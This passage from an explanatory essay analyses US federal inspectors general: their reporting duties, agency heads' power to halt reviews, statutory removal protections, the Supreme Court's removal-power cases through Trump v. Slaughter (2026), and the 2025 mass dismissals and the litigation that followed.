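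If the records suggest that the contractor billed for courses that never took place, the IG must promptly tell the Attorney General, and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Meanwhile, the auditors finish their report and recommend that the department recover the money and check attendance before paying again. The IG sends the report to the secretary and the relevant congressional committees, and posts it online. If the report names the contractor, the company has 30 days to send a written response, which the IG must normally attach.

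The secretary cannot suppress the report, but she can reject its advice. Under the U.S. Code, she has six months to decide what to do about each recommendation in an audit, and 12 months from the date of the report to finish whatever she agrees to do.

After that, the IG can only keep bringing the matter up. Every six months, the IG must send the agency head a report that identifies earlier recommendations the agency has not carried out and describes any attempt to interfere with the IG's work, including long delays in providing records. The secretary has 30 days to send the report to Congress, and she can add comments but not change it. If she wants to frustrate the audit, her best chance is probably to accept the recommendations, do very little, and hope that nobody in Congress notices they are still on the list.

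### The seven-day letter

An IG who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems in an agency's programmes must report them to the agency head immediately, without waiting for the next semiannual report. The head then has seven calendar days to send the report to Congress, unaltered but with any comments the head wishes to add.

This "seven-day letter" requires the agency head to report his own agency's problem to Congress, but gives him a week to start fixing it. It may be most useful as a threat, since an agency head who knows a letter is coming has a strong reason to fix the problem first.

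A similar rule covers urgent complaints from intelligence employees. In 2019 Michael Atkinson, the IG for the intelligence community, judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised that the rule did not apply. Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees that the complaint existed, without revealing its contents. Within weeks they had the complaint and the House had begun an impeachment inquiry. The IG's reporting line to Congress worked, though it helped that the opposition controlled the House and was eager for the information. Trump removed Atkinson the following spring.

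### When an agency head can halt a review

In a few departments, the head can stop an IG's work to protect secrets. The Justice Department statute, as reproduced on the legal reference site Counsel Stack, lets the Attorney General halt an audit or investigation that requires sensitive information about subjects such as undercover operations, confidential sources, intelligence, and ongoing civil or criminal investigations. Those investigations are a large part of the department's work.

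The U.S. Code (2021) gives the Treasury secretary a similar power, which extends to information that could endanger people under Secret Service protection. The defense secretary can halt reviews at four intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, if he decides that vital national security interests require it. The governors of the Postal Service can also stop their IG in sensitive cases.

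An agency head who uses these powers must explain why. The defense secretary must send Congress his reasons within seven days. The Attorney General must give the IG written reasons, as Grassley and Conyers (2014), two senior members of Congress, reminded the Justice Department. An agency head can therefore block an inquiry but cannot easily hide that it existed. Legislators may still struggle to judge from a classified note whether the secret needed protecting.

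Light (2015), who has written a history of the IGs, accepted in Senate testimony that Congress had given the Attorney General more authority over the Justice Department's IG than the general supervision all IGs are under. But he objected to making that IG ask permission to see confidential information. The IG would have to justify each request, while the Attorney General would not have to justify a refusal or a delay.

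### What Congress added in 2008, 2016 and 2022

Under the 1978 Act, the president could remove an IG at any time but had to tell Congress why. The Inspector General Reform Act of 2008 required him to send the reasons in writing at least 30 days before the removal, so that Congress could object while the IG was still in office. It also gave IGs access to independent lawyers. A department's own lawyers have a conflict of interest when they advise an IG on whether he may see its files.

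In 2015, Justice Department lawyers issued an opinion that took a narrow view of the department IG's right to grand jury, wiretap and credit information. The IG's office said the opinion undermined its independence (DOJ OIG, 2015). The Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 gave IGs access to agency records "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless Congress has passed a law that expressly mentions IGs and limits their access. An agency can no longer rely on a general confidentiality law to refuse them records.

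Most IGs still need the Attorney General's approval to see grand jury material. The Attorney General has 15 days to decide on a request and can refuse it for reasons such as a risk to an ongoing prosecution, but must then explain the refusal to Congress. The 2016 law also lets IGs compare computer records from different agencies without the usual privacy procedures. For example, an IG can check a list of benefit payments against a list of deaths.

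In 2022 Congress tightened the rules on removal. The president's notice must now give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". If anyone is investigating the IG, the notice must identify the investigators and include any completed findings. The president must usually give 15 days' notice before suspending an IG, and cannot normally do so during the 30 days before a removal. Without that rule, the president could suspend the IG immediately and let the notice period run out.

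The 2022 law also limits who can serve as acting IG. In May 2020, Trump named the head of the Transportation Department's pipeline safety agency as the department's acting IG, which put that official in charge of auditing his own agency. Now the IG's designated first assistant takes over automatically. The president can choose someone else only if that person has recently worked in an IG's office, and only after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Within 15 days of a removal, the acting IG must tell Congress what the office was working on, which makes it harder to drop an investigation quietly.

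The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) places the rules for dismissing inspectors general (IGs) between removal without limits and removal only for cause. The president has to give Congress a detailed reason, but the reason doesn't have to be a good one. The rules also work only if the president follows them, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen IGs without giving notice.

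### Presidential and agency appointees

The president appoints the IGs of the large departments, while most smaller bodies choose their own. The Archivist of the United States, for example, appoints the IG who audits the National Archives and can dismiss that IG after giving Congress the same 30 days' notice. Gary Kepplinger, then GAO's general counsel, argued that an IG is more independent the further the appointing official is from the audited body. On that view, the president is a better choice than the Archivist. Others worry that presidential appointment makes the job more political.

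IGs appointed by their agencies can still be harder to remove than those appointed by the president. The president can dismiss an IG alone, but where a board or commission runs an agency, two-thirds of its members must agree in writing. The Postal Service's IG has a seven-year term and can be removed only for a cause such as neglect of duty, and only if at least seven of the nine governors agree. Requiring a vote protects an IG most when board members are divided, but they may all want to avoid the same embarrassment.

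### Who inspects the inspectors?

The 2008 law created the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), to which all statutory IGs belong. They elect a chair from among themselves, although an official from OMB, the White House budget office, serves as executive chair. CIGIE trains staff, recommends candidates for vacant IG posts and settles disputes about which IG should handle a case. It also organises peer reviews, in which one IG's office checks whether another's work meets professional standards. Member offices pay for most of this, but OMB can hold up the money, as it did in 2025.

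CIGIE's Integrity Committee receives complaints against IGs and senior people in their offices. Its six members are four IGs, an FBI representative and the director of the Office of Government Ethics. The committee reviews each complaint and can refer it for investigation, but it cannot dismiss anyone. If its chair learns of particularly serious or flagrant problems in an IG's office, the chair must report them to that IG immediately. The IG then has seven days to send the report to the president, Congress and the agency head, so IGs are themselves subject to a seven-day letter.

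Having IGs in the majority makes it harder for an agency head to get rid of a critic with a trumped-up complaint, but it also means that IGs are judged mostly by their colleagues. Members of Congress have questioned whether the process is fair and transparent enough, and in May 2026 GAO recommended more standard procedures and better reporting.

### Can an officer serve two superiors?

An inspector general (IG) with two superiors may end up loyal to neither. If the secretary of the agency thinks the IG is gathering material for Congress to use against her, she and her staff will stop speaking frankly, and the IG will lose the inside knowledge that justified placing the office within the agency. Congress will stop trusting the IG's reports if it thinks the IG is too close to the secretary.

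The Senate committee recognised this tension in 1978 and thought, probably rightly, that the advantages "far outweigh" the risks. Most of the time the two superiors want the same thing, such as getting the money back from the training contractor. They also generally receive the same reports, which makes it hard for an IG to tell them different things. Their interests conflict most when the secretary has something to hide, and the law clearly requires that Congress be told in that case.

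A less obvious conflict arises when the secretary wants the IG's help. After widespread fraud in pandemic relief programmes, both the Biden administration and the second Trump administration involved IGs in developing programmes to prevent fraud. IGs know how fraud works, so it makes sense to consult them before the money goes out. But the Congressional Research Service points out that they may later have to audit, and perhaps criticise, procedures they helped to design. The ban on running programmes doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover giving advice. Even without an improper order, an IG could gradually come to see the agency's work as his own.

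The agency and Congress also have unequal power over an IG. The president or the agency head can dismiss an IG, so an IG who wants to keep the job has more reason to worry about them than about a committee chairman.

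## The case that watchdogs must answer to the elected executive

Supporters of a strong presidency think the president's power to dismiss an inspector general (IG) is what makes the IG's power legitimate, though the dismissal power looks like a flaw in the law to anyone who wants fearless inspectors.

### Whom can voters blame?

Suppose an IG spends two years investigating a housing official who did nothing wrong. The inquiry wrecks her career, and her colleagues stop approving loans for fear of being investigated too. Angry voters cannot vote the IG out, and voting against the president makes little sense if he had no power to stop the inquiry. If he could have dismissed the IG, voters can hold him responsible for choosing not to.

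An inspector general cannot order a department to do anything, but an investigation can still do a lot of damage, and someone has to decide which ones are worth the money. The two parties would probably disagree, for example, about whether to examine conditions in immigration detention or fraud in disability benefits. Supporters of executive control argue that an unelected official should not have the final say over such choices.

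Protecting an official from the president doesn't remove politics either. Chief Justice John Roberts made this point in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that turned much of this view into law. Officials the president cannot dismiss often become more obedient to Congress. But each of the 535 legislators answers to a single state or district, so voters can hardly hold any one of them responsible for what an agency does.

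A president also has some reason to want honest inspectors, much as a Chinese emperor did. When a department wastes money, he has less to spend on what he promised, and he or his party has to face the voters.

### Complaints about watchdogs at work

Critics also complain that, in practice, watchdogs make officials too cautious. An official who approves a loan that goes bad may appear in an audit report, while one who delays a hundred good loans probably won't, so both learn to ask for another signature. This is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody records the good projects that officials were too nervous to approve.

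Another complaint is that IGs can pursue their own politics, or their patron's. *Trump Is Turning Government Watchdogs Into MAGA Lapdogs*, an opinion article in The Daily Beast, accuses two IGs whom Trump appointed of promoting his administration's initiatives. If that is right, partisan inquiries are a real danger, but giving the president more control over IGs would worsen the danger of inquiries that serve the president.

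Some watchdogs also misbehave. Charles Edwards, a former acting IG of the Department of Homeland Security, pleaded guilty in 2022 to a scheme to steal government software and databases. The IGs' own council handles complaints about them, but GAO found that it had missed deadlines for finishing investigations, discarded complaints it should have pursued and failed to properly monitor possible conflicts of interest, according to *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* (Lucas 2026).

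Somebody therefore needs the power to remove a bad IG, but a president who could dismiss IGs only for cause could still remove one who stole. To justify removal without cause, supporters of presidential control must rely on either the argument about voters or the Constitution.

### The Justice Department's objection in 1977

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, made the constitutional argument in 1977, before Congress passed the Inspector General Act. Reviewing a bill to create IGs across the government, the office objected that they would have obligations to both the executive and Congress, which could conflict. The bill also required the president to tell Congress why he had removed an IG, and the office considered this an improper restriction on a power that was his alone.

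Congress passed the Act the following year with both features, and President Carter signed it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the lawyers were right.

### From a postmaster to the independent counsel

The Constitution sets out how the president appoints officers, but the only method it gives for removing them is impeachment. The First Congress debated removal in 1789, when it created the first departments. James Madison argued that the president must be able to dismiss officials, so that they would depend on him and he would depend on the people. Congress then passed laws that assumed he had this power.

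The Supreme Court adopted Madison's view in *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, although a statute required it. The Court held the statute unconstitutional, because a president who is responsible for executing the laws must be able to dismiss the people who execute them for him.

Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court created a large exception. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who disliked regulation, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his back pay. The justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt because they considered the commission's work mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" rather than executive. Congress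 later created many more agencies whose leaders the president could not dismiss at will.

*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) is the closest of these cases to an IG's position. It concerned an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated suspected crimes by senior officials and whom the Attorney General could remove only for cause. The Court upheld the arrangement by seven votes to one, deciding that the limit on removal did not unduly interfere with the president's exercise of executive power.

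From 2010 the Court moved back towards *Myers*. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) it struck down the two layers of protection for members of an accounting board, whom only another protected body could remove, and only for cause. In *Seila Law* (2020) it ruled that the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must be removable at will. Ballotpedia notes that *Collins v. Yellen* did the same for the head of the housing finance regulator in 2021, though *Humphrey's Executor* still applied to commissions.

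### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. It held that the limit on removing FTC commissioners violated the separation of powers, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

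Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person, the president. Officials who help him use it are exercising his power, so he must be able to remove them. Otherwise they could use it against his wishes, and voters could not hold him responsible. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court, and Roberts considered all of this executive work.

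Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution's silence on removal left the matter to Congress and the president. For well over a century, the two branches had agreed to keep some work, such as managing nuclear energy, at a distance from party politics. She thought the ruling gave the president a power that even the English Crown had lacked, and turned his duty to execute the laws into permission to defy them.

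Roberts probably has the stronger argument about the FTC's powers, since it is hard to describe suing a company for billions of dollars as anything but executing the law. Sotomayor has the stronger argument about the history. Nobody at the Constitutional Convention debated removal, and the 1789 laws that let the president dismiss three secretaries are weak support for a rule that Congress may never protect a commissioner from removal.

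The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Trump tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, in August 2025. *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that lower courts let her stay while she challenged the dismissal, and the government asked the justices to remove her in the meantime. The justices refused on the same day they decided *Slaughter*. The vote in *Trump v. Cook* was 5–4, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), and Cook can keep her job until the lower courts finish with the case.

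The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) goes further and says *Cook* upheld the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". Early Congresses chartered two national banks that influenced monetary policy and that the president did not fully control. The dissenters asked why only monetary policy should get this exception. The exception is unlikely to cover IGs, because Congress created the first modern ones in the 1970s.

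### Does an inspector general exercise executive power?

*Slaughter* ruled only on FTC commissioners, so lawyers must infer from its reasoning what it means for IGs. Roberts accepted that an agency with no executive power may fall outside the president's removal power. Quoting a 1976 case, he noted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may merely help Congress to legislate.

Much of an IG's work fits that description. When auditors compare a training programme's invoices with its attendance lists and report the result to Congress, they don't compel anyone to act.

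But the IG may also subpoena the training contractor's records. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties, and he counted both investigation and prosecution among the typically executive powers. Subpoena power alone may not show that an IG exercises executive power, since congressional committees issue subpoenas too. But IG agents can also make arrests and carry out search warrants under the Attorney General's supervision, and it is hard to classify an arrest as help with legislation.

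A court would therefore probably find that an IG exercises some executive power. Congress could make that finding less likely by giving audits and criminal investigations to separate offices, but then the auditor who spotted the false invoices would have to persuade another office to pursue the contractor.

### Principal or inferior officer?

A principal officer, such as a cabinet secretary, has no superior except the president, while an inferior officer works under a principal officer. The distinction matters because *Slaughter* left open whether Congress may still protect inferior officers from removal, as the Court had allowed in *Morrison*.

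The agency head's "general supervision" of an IG suggests that the IG is an inferior officer. But courts have sometimes called this supervision "nominal", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (2021). If nobody below the president really directs an IG, the IG looks more like a principal officer, whom the president can dismiss at will. Rules that shield IGs from the agency head could therefore make it harder for Congress to limit the president's power to remove them.

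The 35 IGs whom agencies appoint have a simpler case for protection from removal. The Constitution lets department heads appoint only inferior officers, so these IGs cannot be principal officers. The rulings that allow limits on removal also mostly concern people appointed by a department head or a court. Myers, whom the president had appointed with the Senate's consent, lost. The IG at the National Archives may have a stronger legal claim to protection than the one at the Department of Defense, who has far more to investigate.

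Before *Slaughter*, the legal outlook for protecting IGs from dismissal was better. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service concluded that Congress could probably bar the dismissal of most IGs without cause, because their unusual mixture of powers seemed to fall within the exceptions the Court then recognised, but it warned that the law was still changing. It also doubted that Congress could give this protection to IGs who worked for a board whose members were already protected, since the Court had rejected double protection in 2010.

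*Slaughter* eliminated the exception to the president's removal power for commissions and left the one for inferior officers in doubt. But it may have helped the Postal Service's IG. The postal governors can remove that IG only for cause, and they had similar protection. If the president can now dismiss the governors at will, only one layer of for-cause protection remains between the president and the IG.

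### Is a duty to give notice a limit on removal?

For most IGs, the main protection from removal is the 30-day notice rule, which Judge Ana Reyes found Trump had broken in January 2025.

The argument against this rule is that a president who must wait 30 days to remove an official cannot dismiss that official at will. If an IG is doing serious harm, the president remains responsible for it for another month, although he can sometimes suspend the IG. In 1977 the Justice Department objected even to a president having to explain a removal, and the current law requires a much more detailed explanation. In *Slaughter*, the Court also rejected an argument that Congress may reasonably require a president to follow "certain processes" before removing someone.

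But the president can still remove any IG for any reason he is willing to put in writing. Requiring written reasons also helps voters know whom to blame, which was Roberts's reason for giving presidents the power to remove officials. A court that gave weight to that reasoning could uphold the duty to explain even if it struck down the waiting period.

Most of the Inspector General Act would probably survive such a ruling. The Supreme Court has usually struck out an invalid limit on removal and left the rest of the law in force, so IGs would keep their access to records and their duty to report to Congress. A president might then revive the other objection from 1977 and claim control over what his subordinates tell Congress. Presidents have tolerated dual reporting for almost fifty years, but that would not help the Act's defenders much, because Roberts gave little weight to modern practice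 when he struck down the FTC's protection.

### Maurene Comey and the watchdog's staff

An IG depends on auditors and investigators, most of whom have civil service protection. In July 2025 the Justice Department fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in Manhattan and daughter of the former FBI director James Comey. The email dismissing her cited only Article II of the Constitution and unspecified laws. Civil service law allows such a dismissal only for a cause that will "promote the efficiency of the service", and requires notice and a chance to respond.

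In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026), trial judge Jesse Furman ruled on 26 October that the department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey. The government had argued that prosecutors exercise the president's own powers, so Congress could not limit their removal. Furman replied that the Supreme Court had for nearly two centuries let Congress restrict the removal of inferior officers, and that a lower court could not discard those precedents. He awarded Comey back pay until 20 December 2025, when she appeared to have taken another job. He did not decide whether the firing was political retaliation, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Rules Trump DOJ Unlawfully Fired Maurene Comey*.

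If Congress can protect a prosecutor, whose work is among the most executive in government, it can surely protect an auditor who checks invoices. A president who replaced an inspector general would still have to deal with the old one's staff, who know which cases are unfinished.

This protection may not last. The Justice Department told ABC News that it would appeal "in due course", according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge rules Trump DOJ 'unlawfully' fired Maurene Comey*. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reports that a separate appeal, over the firing of two immigration judges, could also affect federal workers generally.

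An administration can also avoid Furman's ruling by citing civil service law instead of the Constitution. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* explains that Furman could hear the case because the government had relied on Article II. Otherwise, Maurene Comey would have had to go first to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members have probably lost their own protection because of *Slaughter*. The government can also move jobs out of the protected category. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, pointed out that a 2026 rule exposes tens of thousands more positions to such a move by treating them as policy-related.

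### What voters need to know

The argument from elections depends on voters knowing what the president's officials have done. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's view that having a single executive makes it easier for people to discover "the misconduct of the persons they trust". IG reports are one way they discover it. If the president can dismiss an IG before a damaging report comes out, he can use a power meant to serve voters to keep them from learning what his officials did.

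This reply gives a good reason to treat watchdogs differently from regulators. The FTC's unelected commissioners can fine a company, so it matters that someone elected controls them. An IG mostly produces information, and the president can reject the IG's advice. The reply is weaker for an IG's criminal investigators, who use force against private people.

Elections are also a blunt way to punish a president for one bad dismissal, and a president in his second term cannot run again. Gorsuch wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing". He was worried about presidents controlling regulators that make rules and judge cases, but the same worry applies to presidents controlling the officials who check up on them.

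### Moving the inspectors to Congress

One response to presidential control is to move IGs to the legislative branch. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* raises this possibility after Trump dismissed 17 IGs and demoted or replaced at least three others. *Slaughter* makes the move more attractive, because Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own functions.

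A legislative IG would be much safer from the president but could no longer do all of its current work. Under *Bowsher v. Synar*, an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the law, so the agents who arrest dishonest contractors would have to remain in the executive branch. The auditors would also lose much of the inside knowledge that distinguishes them from GAO's, and without it there would be little point in creating 70 small copies of GAO.

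Congress could also keep IGs where they are and use its other powers. Discussing agencies generally, the Congressional Research Service suggests that the Senate can withhold consent from nominees and that Congress can require Senate confirmation for more inferior officers. The Senate could refuse to confirm a president's political allies as IGs. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* argues that Trump has largely brought IGs under his control and that Congress bears much of the responsibility.

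New laws would be harder to pass, since a president who wants control over IGs can veto them. Some reformers focus instead on what IGs do. Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026) want IGs to prioritize work that improves government performance, protects vulnerable people and promotes democratic integrity, and to engage more directly with the public. That might win IGs some support outside government, but it would also give critics more reason to say that unelected inspectors are choosing political priorities.

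## Does legal protection against removal hold?

Whether Congress may limit a president's power to dismiss an inspector general (IG) matters only if the limits work. Supporters think the limits deter dismissals, because a president who has to explain one in writing, or prove misconduct to somebody else, will usually decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Sceptics think the rules only make dismissal harder, and that a ruler who is angry or frightened enough will go ahead anyway.

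Both could be right about different rulers. It helps to ask, for each dismissal, what the price was and whether anybody collected it.

### Reagan dismisses all of them

On 20 January 1981, his first day as president, Ronald Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting inspectors general. The law at the time required only that he tell Congress why. He wrote that he needed the "fullest confidence" in every inspector general, a reason that would justify dismissing anyone.

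Members of both parties objected to the dismissals. L. H. Fountain, a Democratic congressman who had helped create the IGs, and Frank Horton, a Republican, warned that Reagan was politicising the job. The dispute faded after Reagan renominated five of the people he had dismissed and Congress decided it liked his other choices. In April, Fountain said the sudden removals had certainly hurt the offices' work, but he thought much more damage had come from the perception that IGs were ordinary political appointees, who expect to leave when a new president arrives.

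For the next 44 years, according to the Congressional Research Service, IGs stayed in their posts when a new president took over. Presidents seem to have been deterred from removing them, but not by the statute, since the rule on removal was the same in 1989, when George H. W. Bush took office, as it had been in 1981. The difference was that people remembered the 1981 row, and some members of Congress kept reminding each new administration of it. The protection was mostly a custom, and a president who didn't mind another row could ignore it.

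### Walpin and the thirty-day letter

In 2008 Congress required presidents to give their reasons 30 days before removing an IG. Gerald Walpin's case was the first test of this rule. He was the IG at the Corporation for National and Community Service, which runs the AmeriCorps volunteer programme, and he had investigated how a Sacramento charity spent its AmeriCorps money. The charity's founder, Kevin Johnson, was a former basketball star who supported Barack Obama and had since become the city's mayor. Federal prosecutors in Sacramento settled the case and complained about Walpin's conduct.

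On 11 June 2009 Obama notified Congress that he would remove Walpin because he no longer had the fullest confidence in him, a phrase Reagan had used. The White House put Walpin on leave immediately, so he did not work during the notice period. When senators pressed for a better explanation, the White House wrote that Walpin had seemed confused and disoriented at a board meeting. Walpin denied that he was unfit and sued. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2011 and accepted Obama's original statement about confidence as a sufficient reason.

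The notice rule did produce some information, but only because senators asked for it.

In spring 2020 Donald Trump used the same formula twice. On 3 April he notified Congress that he was removing Michael Atkinson, the intelligence IG who had told it about the Ukraine complaint. On 15 May he gave notice that he was removing Steven Linick of the State Department, whose office was investigating alleged misconduct by the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo. Pompeo said he had asked for the removal. Both IGs went on leave at once, as Walpin had.

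That spring Trump also replaced two acting IGs, whom the notice rule did not then cover. One was Glenn Fine at the Defense Department, who therefore lost his role overseeing some $2 trillion in pandemic aid. Some counts list five removals in 2020 because they include Christi Grimm, acting head of the IG's office at the Department of Health and Human Services. Trump nominated a successor after her office reported that hospitals were short of tests and supplies, but the Senate never confirmed the nominee and she kept her job.

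Congress responded in 2022 by requiring presidents to give detailed, case-specific reasons for removing an IG. Joe Biden was the first to do so, in March 2024, when he removed Martin Dickman, the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board. Biden described a misconduct investigation involving Dickman and told Congress more than earlier presidents had, though Senator Chuck Grassley still considered the explanation inadequate. The law had worked roughly as Congress intended. But Biden had a plausible case against the IG of a small agency, so the episode is weak evidence of how the law would affect a president who had no case.

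### The emails of 24 January 2025

On the evening of Friday 24 January 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House personnel office sent IGs a two-sentence email saying their positions were terminated immediately "due to changing priorities". Trump had given Congress neither notice nor reasons.

Accounts of how many people Trump dismissed range from "more than a dozen" to 21, but the best figure for the night of 24 January is 17. Cornett (2025), in *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump*, explains most of the difference. An eighteenth email that night told Loren Sciurba, the deputy IG at the Treasury, that he was no longer IG. The post was vacant, and Sciurba had never held it, even in an acting capacity. His office asked the White House what the email meant but got no answer, and he carried on as before. In a report, Democrats on the Senate Homeland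 Security and Governmental Affairs Committee counted 19 by including the Treasury and Paul Martin, the IG at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), whom Trump dismissed in February. The advocacy group Public Citizen counts four dismissals after January, including at least one of an acting IG, for a total of 21.

The Treasury email is decent evidence that nobody had reviewed the IGs one by one. Trump called the dismissals "a very common thing to do" and said of the IGs, "I don't know them." The White House described them as "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

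American Oversight's *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General* offers a different motive, noting that several of the offices had looked into companies belonging to Elon Musk, then a close ally of Trump. The Defense Department's IG had opened a review of SpaceX in late 2024, and the Agriculture Department's had investigated Neuralink. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because Musk's companies deal with much of the federal government, and a president who dismissed 17 IGs at random would probably have removed a few who were examining them.

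The timing of some later dismissals is harder to attribute to chance. On 10 February 2025, Martin's office warned that staff cuts at USAID had put $489 million of food at risk. Trump dismissed him the next day. In May, the acting IG at the Education Department, René Rocque, told Congress that the department was denying her documents and access to staff. Trump replaced her within two weeks. *Undoing Accountability*, Pasternak's Public Citizen report, also cites Joe Allen at the housing finance regulator, who lost his job in November 2025 while preparing to tell Congress that his agency was not cooperating.

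Mike Ware, who chaired the IGs' council and was among the 17, told the White House on the night of the emails that the messages were not legally sufficient to dismiss anyone. He may have been right, but it made little practical difference because agency heads cut off the IGs' access to their buildings, computers and networks. An IG works inside the agency, so the agency can enforce a dismissal quickly even if it is unlawful.

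Congress could still have punished Trump for the removals. Grassley and Dick Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask for the missing notice and reasons. Eight months later they had received no reply, CBS News reported, and the Republican Senate had begun to confirm replacements.

### Why Judge Reyes refused to reinstate them

Eight of the 17 dismissed inspectors general sued on 12 February 2025. They asked the court to declare their dismissals ineffective, order the agencies to let them work, and award back pay. But Eric Soskin, the Transportation Department inspector general whom Trump had also dismissed, filed a brief supporting the government.

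On 24 September, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law by removing the IGs without giving Congress 30 days' notice or explaining why. But she refused to reinstate them.

A court will normally reinstate someone only if they would otherwise suffer *irreparable harm*, meaning harm that the court cannot make good later, for example with money. Nobody disputed that a president may remove an IG, so if Reyes reinstated the IGs, Trump could send Congress a proper letter and remove them again 30 days later. The IGs had therefore lost 30 days in office through the lack of notice, and a month's salary can compensate for most of that. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* quotes her calling the failure "a statutory violation, not a structural breach". She added that the IGs had "deserved better from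 their government".

Reyes had worried since March that reinstated IGs might serve only 30 days, and spend them on leave. That month she asked the lawyers why the public should want them back on those terms. The 2022 law should have eased that worry, since it normally bars a president from suspending an IG during the notice period. But a judge could reasonably doubt that an administration that had ignored one part of the law would obey another.

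Her reasoning is sound for the eight plaintiffs, but Congress wrote the 30-day notice rule mainly so that legislators could find out which investigations were under way, object to the removal, and see that somebody took over the files. A month's back pay does not help a committee that never learned what the Defense Department's IG was working on. The plaintiffs had lost little. Congress had lost more but did not sue, although some senators filed a brief supporting the IGs.

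Reyes put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*. She wrote that limits on removal were "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice", according to Law & Crime. After the Court ruled for Trump in June 2026, the two sides reported back to her, and on 20 July she set a timetable for motions for summary judgment, which would let her decide the case without a trial. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth* showed no relief by then, 18 months after the emails. The eight can now realistically hope for, at most, money and a declaration that Trump broke the law.

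A later dismissal suggests that a court finding without a remedy may not change a president's behaviour. In October 2025, the month after the ruling, Trump dismissed Parisa Salehi, the IG of the Export-Import Bank. Pasternak reports that he again gave Congress neither proper notice nor a reason.

### The successors

Trump was slow to fill the posts. In July 2025, 39 IG positions across the government were vacant, and in October more than three-quarters of the positions filled by the president were vacant. During a vacancy, the first assistant takes over as acting IG, but one who had seen what happened to Rocque would think carefully before writing to Congress.

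Many of the eventual nominees came from the administration. Pasternak cites a count by the news site Government Executive, which found that six of the first eight had held political or policy jobs under Trump. Cheryl Mason went from advising the secretary of veterans affairs to being his department's IG. John Walk made the same move at the Agriculture Department, and Christopher Fox moved from the staff of the director of national intelligence to the post Atkinson once held. The Senate, which alone can enforce the Inspector General Act's rule against choosing IGs by party, confirmed them.

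The Health and Labor IGs have attracted the most criticism. A former Interior Department IG who had also chaired the IGs' council wrote the Daily Beast opinion article that called them lapdogs. He objected to letters that T. March Bell, the Health IG, sent to every state's Medicaid fraud unit, threatening to cut off its funding. In the letters, Bell deplored past failures and declared that "under President Trump and Vice President Vance's leadership, that ends today." Anthony D'Esposito, the Labor IG and a former Republican congressman, issued a joint directive with the acting labor secretary telling banks to freeze nearly $1 billion in unspent money linked to pandemic unemployment fraud. The former Interior IG argued that both men had come close to running programmes, which the Act forbids.

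The charge is stronger against D'Esposito, because an IG who signs an order with the secretary will have trouble auditing what it achieved. Bell can answer that his office has long certified the state fraud units, so warning them about their funding is not obviously outside his role. Praising the president in an official letter is much harder to defend.

Both men have been open about their support for the administration. At his Senate hearing, Bell said he would support the initiatives of Trump and of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary he was about to oversee. D'Esposito told an interviewer that he would not hide his conservative views or his support for the administration's priorities. Someone who thinks watchdogs should answer to the elected president may see nothing wrong with this, but a whistleblower with evidence against the labor secretary now has good reason to hesitate before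 calling D'Esposito's hotline.

In March 2025 employees of the dismissed IGs' offices described a similar worry to Senate staff. One said colleagues had felt safe doing their work because of the Inspector General Act, but had learned that it "doesn't protect us at all". Another said that everyone down to the entry-level auditors had noticed what happened to Martin. The interviews were anonymous and conducted for a report by the president's opponents, so they may overstate how worried staff were. But if the remarks are at all typical, dismissing an IG can also frighten many of the staff who remain.

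### Fewer audits, and why that is hard to interpret

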